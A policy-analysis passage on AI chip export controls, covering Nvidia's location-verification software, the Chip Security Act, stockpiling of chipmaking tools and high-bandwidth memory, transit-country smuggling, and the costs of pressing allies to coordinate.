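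Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the health of a data centre's chips. The customer installs a program on each server, and the program sends readings on performance, power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software infers location from these readings and from communication delays.

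On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software to show where their chips are during BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

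Nvidia has given no start date and has not explained how the audits will work. It has not named a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement doesn't seem to cover universities, telecoms companies or resellers, and a smuggler could pose as any of these.

The software is also weaker on older chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with Nvidia's last three generations but cryptographically verifies a chip's identity only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, which make up most of the chips in the Megaspeed allegations, belong to the oldest of the three, so Nvidia has to trust what the customer's server reports about them. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could close this gap.

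The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says the location estimate is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to detect a transfer between two firms in Kuala Lumpur.

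Rajaraman and colleagues propose replacing the internet connection with a 5G radio inside the chip's own package. The radio would answer a private mobile-phone mast at each approved site, run by a licensed carrier rather than the chip's owner. Response times on ordinary 5G vary too much for this, with replies that weren't relayed taking about 27 to 57 ms in the team's simulations. A faster 5G service cut the spread to 2.6 ms, which would still let a smuggled chip go undetected up to about 260 km away. The simulated system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away.

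The design exists only in simulation, with one chip per mast, and nobody has tested it against real radio traffic. It would also need new chips, so it would not work on those already sold.

### Silence and interference

A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that the check therefore doesn't work during shipping and storage, when most of the alleged diversions took place. The Supermicro servers, for example, allegedly went on to China before anyone in Southeast Asia switched them on.

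A missing report can still be a warning if one was expected. Suppose BIS kept a register of exported chips and required each to report within 60 days of delivery and weekly after that. Under that rule, the Gigabyte rack found in Shanghai would have stopped reporting from Malaysia, and someone could have asked why within weeks. Some chips would stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown or a power cut, so BIS would need staff to follow up.

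An operator can also interfere with the timing, either by lengthening the delay with a roundabout route or by shortening it with a private cable that is faster than the system's designers assumed. Neither method can make a signal travel faster than light, so a longer delay helps a smuggler only if officials accept slow replies, and a shorter one only if the limit is loose. Someone who controls a landmark server is more dangerous because they can record any time they like. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key is also more dangerous, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

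Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a particular address and placing many servers near high-risk countries, which would tighten the limits and make a single corrupted server less useful. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard, and it seems fair here too, because a smuggler who has to defeat the check on thousands of chips every week is likely to make a mistake on some of them.

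Neither a count of the servers nor even a perfect location check would show whether a data centre was renting its chips to a Chinese company.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that move to or within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, using techniques feasible at the time.

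Despite the bill's reputation, it does not insist on tracking. A 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the choices:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by an American company that it still controls its chips
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves

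Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also reads the March 2026 text to mean that any one of these is enough and that Commerce chooses which. A cautious department could therefore satisfy the act by doing more of the inspections it already does. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would leave time for the kind of staging that the Supermicro indictment describes.

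As of 4 December 2026 the act was not yet law, but it was due to go into the annual defence bill alongside the MATCH Act. Eastland reports that the act's text changed little in the negotiations and that it would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the president signed the defence bill at the end of December, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to issue the requirement. The requirement would apparently apply to chips already abroad only if someone re-exported or transferred them.

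The main industry argument against the bill has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nobody put that in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But two and a half weeks later the company announced that its software would verify locations for government audits, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

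### Who runs the servers and who sees the data

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers build and run the landmark servers and that BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to run a check. Fleet Intelligence works similarly. Nvidia and the customer see the data, and BIS sees it during an audit. The host government sees the data only if one of them shares it.

This is cheap and quick to set up, but Nvidia would be running a test that could make it lose customers if the results were bad. If BIS let the chip's owner start the check, the owner could also choose a convenient moment, so it would be better for the server to set random times.

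Fleet Intelligence also collects far more than a location check needs, including power and performance readings. A signature and a time are enough to calculate a chip's maximum distance. The readings show how busy a data centre is, which its owner may regard as a trade secret, and a foreign government might reasonably object to an American company holding them for every large data centre in its country.

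Host states have reasons to accept the simpler check. It doesn't require foreign officers to enter a building, and it could give Malaysia a list of who has which chips, which its trade minister says he lacks. Malaysia could also run a landmark server itself. If Nvidia published the keys that verify its chips' signatures, any government could time the chips' replies without relying on Nvidia or Washington. American officials might not trust a Malaysian server, but they could put their own in Singapore and compare the results. A smuggler would then have to deceive both servers.

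Ansari lists sovereignty among the main obstacles to controls built into hardware. Host states would accept location checks more readily if they received the results and if a good record brought faster licences. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a 2026 news report, reports that the bill's supporters say the checks would let American companies sell to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear of diversion. But neither the bill's listed mechanisms nor Nvidia's announcement promises faster licences.

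Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would gladly install the software if it helped customers get approval. He also worried about the new rules "vilifying an entire region".

### Nvidia's objections and China's

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, argues that the company's chips do not and should not contain hidden means of switching them off. He warns that hospitals, air-traffic systems and cars depend on the same products, and that hackers could look for any control that officials can use. He cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that kept a copy of each key for the government. Researchers found a flaw in it, and few buyers wanted it. He also rejects the comparison with software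 for finding a lost phone, because phone owners choose to turn that software on.

These are good arguments against a remote off-switch, but a location check doesn't require one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could not disable a smuggled chip through Fleet Intelligence even if it found one in China. The 5G proposal, by contrast, would let a chip run only while it held a short-lived permit, renewed each time it passed a check, so a fault at the mast or an attack on it could stop a legitimate data centre. The designers chose expiring permits over an earlier scheme that erased the chip's key. That choice limits the damage but doesn't remove the risk.

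Reber's point about consent applies more widely. Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as optional, and Converge Digest reported Nvidia's assurance that the service included no hardware tracking technology. A year later, Nvidia required some customers to use it to prove where their chips were. The software still adds no tracking hardware, but buyers who were told it was voluntary may doubt Nvidia's later assurances.

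China objected before any of this was in place. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chip tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such a backdoor, and no public evidence has shown otherwise.

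Beijing had some basis for concern, since American lawmakers were proposing to make chips report their location. Beijing also had an interest in steering buyers towards Huawei. Nvidia has since partly addressed the concern by publishing the source code of the program that customers install, so anyone can see what it collects. Customers cannot inspect Nvidia's cloud service in this way, and may not be able to inspect the chip's firmware.

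The objection now costs Nvidia less in China, where the company has stopped selling the H200, but it could matter more in Southeast Asia. A Chinese-owned data centre in Johor would have to install American monitoring software to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and Beijing could use the blocking power it adopted in April 2026 to press the parent company to refuse.

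## Does coordination between states reduce leakage?

Coordination should help most where several countries can supply the same goods. Chipmaking tools are the best test case, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted them on different dates and customs records show what China bought in between. The evidence is also fairly good for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but limited for transit countries.

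### Tools: buying ahead of the rules

Broad American controls on chipmaking tools took effect in October 2022, Japan's on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands' that September. Japanese and Dutch firms could therefore sell some machines that their American competitors could not for nine months or more.

China's total imports of chipmaking equipment fell at first, from $21.6 billion in the first seven months of 2022 to $18 billion in the same months of 2023 (Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*, citing Bloomberg). Buying then accelerated as the allied rules approached. Imports from Japan rose by 41.6% between May and June 2023, the last full month before the Japanese rules, though they were still lower than a year earlier (South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip equipment imports from Japan saw a spike in June*). In the third quarter, total imports were 93% higher than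 a year before (TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3*, 2023), and lithography imports from the Netherlands grew more than sixfold (Laoyaoba's *China's import of chipmaking equipment surge 93% despite curbs*).

DIGITIMES found that the average price of the equipment China imported from the Netherlands rose from about $14 million in 2022 to nearly $30 million in 2023, which suggests that buyers also chose more of the advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) models. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, attributed the rise to a buying spree before the controls took effect.

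Stockpiling probably doesn't explain all of it. Lithography machines take six months to a year to arrive, so those delivered in the third quarter of 2023 were on order by about March. Some buyers may have ordered before October 2022, when few expected controls on this scale.

The Dutch licence requirement did not stop deliveries immediately. The government blocked ASML's shipments only late in the year, according to Semafor's *China slams Washington's 'technological blockade' as it rushes to buy chip-making equipment*. China still imported 32 Dutch lithography systems in January and February 2024, which Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reports was 256% more than a year earlier and 44.8% less than in the previous quarter. If the 44.8% drop compares two months with three, monthly imports fell by only about 17%.

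Stockpiling makes simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. Suppose a factory needs 10 machines a year and learns that a ban will start next January. It buys 20 this year and none next year. Sales fall from 20 to zero, which looks like a complete success, but the factory ends next year with as many machines as it would have had without the ban. The ban doesn't reduce its equipment until the third year. Chinese chipmakers may still be working through their stockpiles. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, who said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought.

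### Tools: did allies fill the gap?

Total purchases kept growing after all three countries had acted. China's imports in the first seven months of 2024 were $25.9 billion, 44% more than in 2023. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, collected data from the five largest toolmakers, which are American, Dutch and Japanese. Their sales to China reached $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

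These totals are a poor test of the controls, because they consist largely of machines that no government had restricted for China as a whole. The committee's figures on particular customers are more useful. It found that the non-American toolmakers greatly increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as the United States tightened its rules, and that these sales fell slightly in early 2025. The increase is consistent with backfill and supports the case for joint controls.

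The finding has some weaknesses. The committee counts a company as restricted if it is on any of three American lists today, though some companies were added only in December 2024 and two of the lists do not themselves restrict exports. The committee also wants tighter controls and relied on the companies' own data. It found leakage on the American side too. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, may have shifted some sales from listed companies to newer replacements that the United States had not yet listed.

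Controls on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are the clearest success. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019, and there is no public evidence that one has reached the country. The committee says China has yet to build a commercially viable EUV machine, or even one of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. But only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, so Washington had to persuade just one government, and no other country could supply them instead.

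American toolmakers avoided rules that depended on where a machine shipped from by shipping from other countries. CSIS compared the three largest American companies' equipment sales to China with equipment exports from the United States to China. The two were nearly equal in 2016, but by 2024 sales were 3.1 times exports. Industry sources told CSIS that the companies had originally moved shipments abroad to avoid the controls legally.

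China's purchases of American chipmaking tools continued to shift toward Southeast Asia in 2025. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, while those from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, a republished Nikkei Asia analysis. An analyst it quotes attributes the increase mainly to American companies' own factories there, which also serve other customers. A rise in Malaysia's technology exports to China is therefore not by itself evidence of smuggling.

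### Memory: a month's notice

The December 2024 US control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covered all three main makers, so South Korea did not need to adopt a matching control and no other foreign producer could replace the lost supply.

The rule's weakness was the notice it gave buyers. According to SemiAnalysis figures reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, China stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and its start. At eight stacks for each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI processor in 2025, those 7 million would supply about 875,000 processors, more than the 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made that year.

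An agreement with Seoul to hold deliveries from the day of the announcement might have cut the stockpile by about half. Malaysia avoided the same problem in July 2025 because its AI chip permit took effect immediately, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025).

The stockpile is now running out. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in 2025 that memory would limit Huawei's output the following year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei has adapted:

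| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the expected chips do not use HBM. Huawei designed these chips for the stage in which a model reads its input, which depends less on fast memory. A company with plenty of HBM would have had little reason to design such a chip, so the design is evidence of a shortage. However, Epoch AI infers the memory type partly from a photograph.

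Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips will supply about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The underlying estimates vary widely, so the size of these gaps matters more than the exact percentages. The US government expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI also takes its forecasts of Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis, so the two firms' estimates are not independent.

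Analysts disagree about how long the shortage will last. Zakaria, in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, calls HBM the main obstacle to China's catching up in advanced AI chips. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, puts China only one product generation behind. Epoch AI takes a position between these, forecasting that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. After that, Huawei's output would be increasingly limited by its weak processors. They are weak partly because SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so the Dutch restriction on those machines would matter more as the memory restriction mattered less.

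### Transit: a permit with no before and after

Malaysia's permit requirement is the obvious test of cooperation by a transit country, but published trade figures are not yet enough to judge its effect. The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records is a combined total for 2024 and 2025, so it can't be used to tell whether smuggling fell after the requirement began in July 2025.

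Earlier figures suggest that trade responds to differences between countries' rules. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's monthly exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion by March 2025. The surge began in December 2023, according to a report relayed by TrendForce. Two months earlier, the United States had extended its licence requirement to more than 40 countries, including Vietnam but not Malaysia.

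That timing fits both smuggling and lawful moves by data-centre companies to a country where they needed no licence, and we can't tell the two apart from the figures.

The Gigabyte rack and the two airport seizures of 2026 show that some traffic continued after the permit, but they don't show whether total traffic rose or fell.

The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam and India as well as Malaysia, so smugglers already had other routes. That is too few shipments to show a shift from one country to another. If better enforcement stopped 60 of every 100 chips diverted through Malaysia and 45 of those then went through India, leakage would fall by only 15 chips, even though Malaysia's own records would show a fall of 60.

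### How far the Cold War and Russian cases carry over

CoCom lasted 45 years, but the evidence on its effects is discouraging. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2023 Hoover Institution paper in which Levin, Hsu and Cho reviewed historical studies, and reports that those studies found no "substantial evidence" of a significant effect on Soviet technological development.

Whether CoCom held back Soviet technology is a different question from whether it reduced leakage. CoCom might have blocked most sales without changing Soviet technology much, for example if Soviet factories could not have used the machines well. In the Toshiba Machine case, by contrast, the machines got through, but their effect on submarine noise is disputed. CoCom also existed throughout the Cold War after 1949, so there is no later Cold War period without it for comparison.

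China's dependence on foreign suppliers probably makes controls more effective against it than they were against the Soviet Union. Chinese AI companies rely heavily on foreign-designed chips, and their domestic suppliers still need foreign tools. Soviet industry was much more isolated from Western suppliers, so it had less to lose when they refused to sell. But China is much richer than the Soviet Union was and can spend far more on replacing what it can't buy.

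The controls on Russia since 2022 are more recent and easier to follow in trade data. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain agreed on a common list of 50 customs codes for the goods that Russian weapons makers most needed, many of them ordinary electronic components. Direct sales from the coalition to Russia fell steeply, but many indirect routes remained through countries that had not joined the controls. Exports to some of Russia's neighbours and to Turkey then rose, and companies in China and Hong Kong became major suppliers of the listed goods.

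Smuggling large numbers of AI chips should be harder than smuggling the components Russia wanted. Distributors worldwide sell ordinary chips by the million, and weapons makers can often switch brands. Few companies make AI servers, and each server has a serial number. Russia could also turn to China, the world's largest manufacturer, whereas China has no comparable supplier outside the controls. But one AI server is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which gives smugglers a strong reason to try.

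The common list would be worth copying even if the results don't carry over. When countries record the same goods under the same codes, investigators can spot a sudden rise in a neighbour's imports. AI servers often share a code with ordinary computers, which is why the Malaysian figures are hard to interpret.

### What the controls did to suppliers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as preliminary work, is the best economic study of the cost of export controls to American companies. It compares American companies with Chinese customers that the United States had added to its export control lists to others of similar size in the same industries that also sold to China.

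The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected when the restrictions were announced, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits, employment and bank lending also fell relative to the comparison companies, but investment did not change significantly. In the three years after the restrictions, the suppliers were no more likely to find new customers in the United States or allied countries.

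The restrictions reduced sales to the listed companies. American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not listed, apparently because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. This caution may have reduced diversion, which the study did not measure, but it also added to the cost.

Chinese buyers partly replaced what they had lost. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers from other foreign countries gained revenue and profits. This is direct evidence of backfill, and it covers more industries than the committee's data on toolmakers. Some of the American losses therefore did not improve security, because a company from another country made the sale instead.

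The $130 billion figure measures what investors expected to lose, and the eventual loss may differ. It also doesn't describe the toolmakers well. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate). Stockpiling inflated those sales, and toolmakers can usually sell to a new factory elsewhere if China doesn't build one. ASML's finance chief said in July 2024 that the company forecasts world demand for chips without a separate forecast for China.

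Lower revenue could also reduce research spending, which would weaken the companies that the controls are meant to keep ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS study that found no harm to innovation at 30 companies by 2024. That was only two years after the broad controls began, which may be too soon for lost revenue to affect new products.

### Smuggling is large, but do the controls still bind?

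One conclusion is that smuggling is a serious problem but the controls still greatly limit China's computing power. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep the controls.

Smuggling is large compared with Huawei's expected output but small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about three-quarters of what it expects Huawei to make in 2026 but less than 3% of what it expects Nvidia to make that year. The memory shortage supports this conclusion. So does Epoch AI's account of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, which returned to Nvidia chips after failing to complete a training run on Huawei's, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

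The strongest evidence against the claim that coordination reduces leakage is remote access. Chinese companies may rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than smugglers are thought to have brought into China. China's total chip supply is also a weak guide to what one company or the army can do, because a few leading users could concentrate a modest supply on their most important projects.

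Even if the controls restrict supply, coordination may not be the reason. American law alone covers Nvidia's chips and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and one Dutch decision stopped exports of EUV machines to China. Coordination matters more for the tools and parts that several countries make. The evidence that other suppliers replace blocked sales is strongest there, and stockpiles have hidden much of any benefit from coordination.

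### Do the controls mainly speed up Chinese substitution?

The first evidence for this conclusion is Chinese companies' behaviour. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, some of them at its suppliers, to removing American technology. The United States did not put YMTC on the Entity List until 2022, and CSIS concludes that the company acted out of fear of future controls. The revenue of Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, grew from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion yuan ($4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025.

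China set targets for replacing foreign tools in 2015, before the American controls of 2018 that CSIS treats as the start of the current policy. China also came to dominate solar panels and did very well in electric cars without facing export controls on either. CSIS found that research spending by Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. It suggests that controls may have slowed this growth by cutting off foreign help, or that stockpiling of foreign machines may have done so by temporarily reducing demand for Chinese ones.

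Later evidence gives the critics more support. Chinese suppliers' share of domestic tool purchases has continued to rise, and Bernstein estimates it at over a quarter for 2026. This would happen if stockpiling had only delayed substitution, but also if Beijing's industrial policy were working as planned, and no study has separated the two explanations.

China's progress is weakest in lithography and HBM, where controls are strict but the technology is also among the hardest to copy. China missed one of its original targets, a domestic immersion DUV machine by 2025. So controls may increase the desire to substitute while making substitution harder.

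Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List cannot buy American parts but can replace many of them with European and Japanese ones. The United States then gives China a reason to build its own tools while U.S. allies supply the parts to do it. CSIS similarly says that partial controls incur nearly all the costs of strict ones and bring few of the benefits. Critics could use the same evidence to argue for fewer controls, since supporters and critics agree that partial ones work poorly.

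### Does pressure on allies cost more than it gains?

American pressure has produced new rules. Japan and the Netherlands restricted tools after American requests, and Malaysia introduced its permit a few months after Washington asked it to monitor shipments. According to Just Security, Article 5.2 of Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States requires Taiwan to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own regulations in return for better access to the American market. Each government also had its own reasons, and some received something in exchange, so it is unclear what threats alone would have achieved.

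By November 2026, Dutch ministers, who had tightened their own controls three times since 2023, were lobbying against the MATCH Act and discussing countermeasures. Industry sources told CSIS that some Chinese customers now require foreign toolmakers to remove American citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. This gives allied companies a commercial reason to avoid American staff and parts. If they do, the American content that gives Washington power over their sales would gradually shrink.

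Nobody has measured how much this has reduced cooperation. A government that resents the pressure may still pass the requested law, then grant more licences or investigate less eagerly. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because licensing decisions are mostly confidential. The committee found that sales to restricted companies fell slightly in early 2025, which is some evidence that the Dutch and Japanese rules had an effect, but sales could also have fallen because customers had already bought enough.

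Park argues that the United States should acknowledge the uneven costs to its allies and offset them. Some compensation might cost Washington little. Just Security points out that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese factories for ASML's DUV machines. That would help the chipmakers but not a Dutch government worried about Chinese retaliation.

Park also notes that disagreements within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China made American policy less credible. An allied government that expects Washington to reverse its position has a reason to wait, because when the rules change, its companies may not win back the Chinese customers they gave up.
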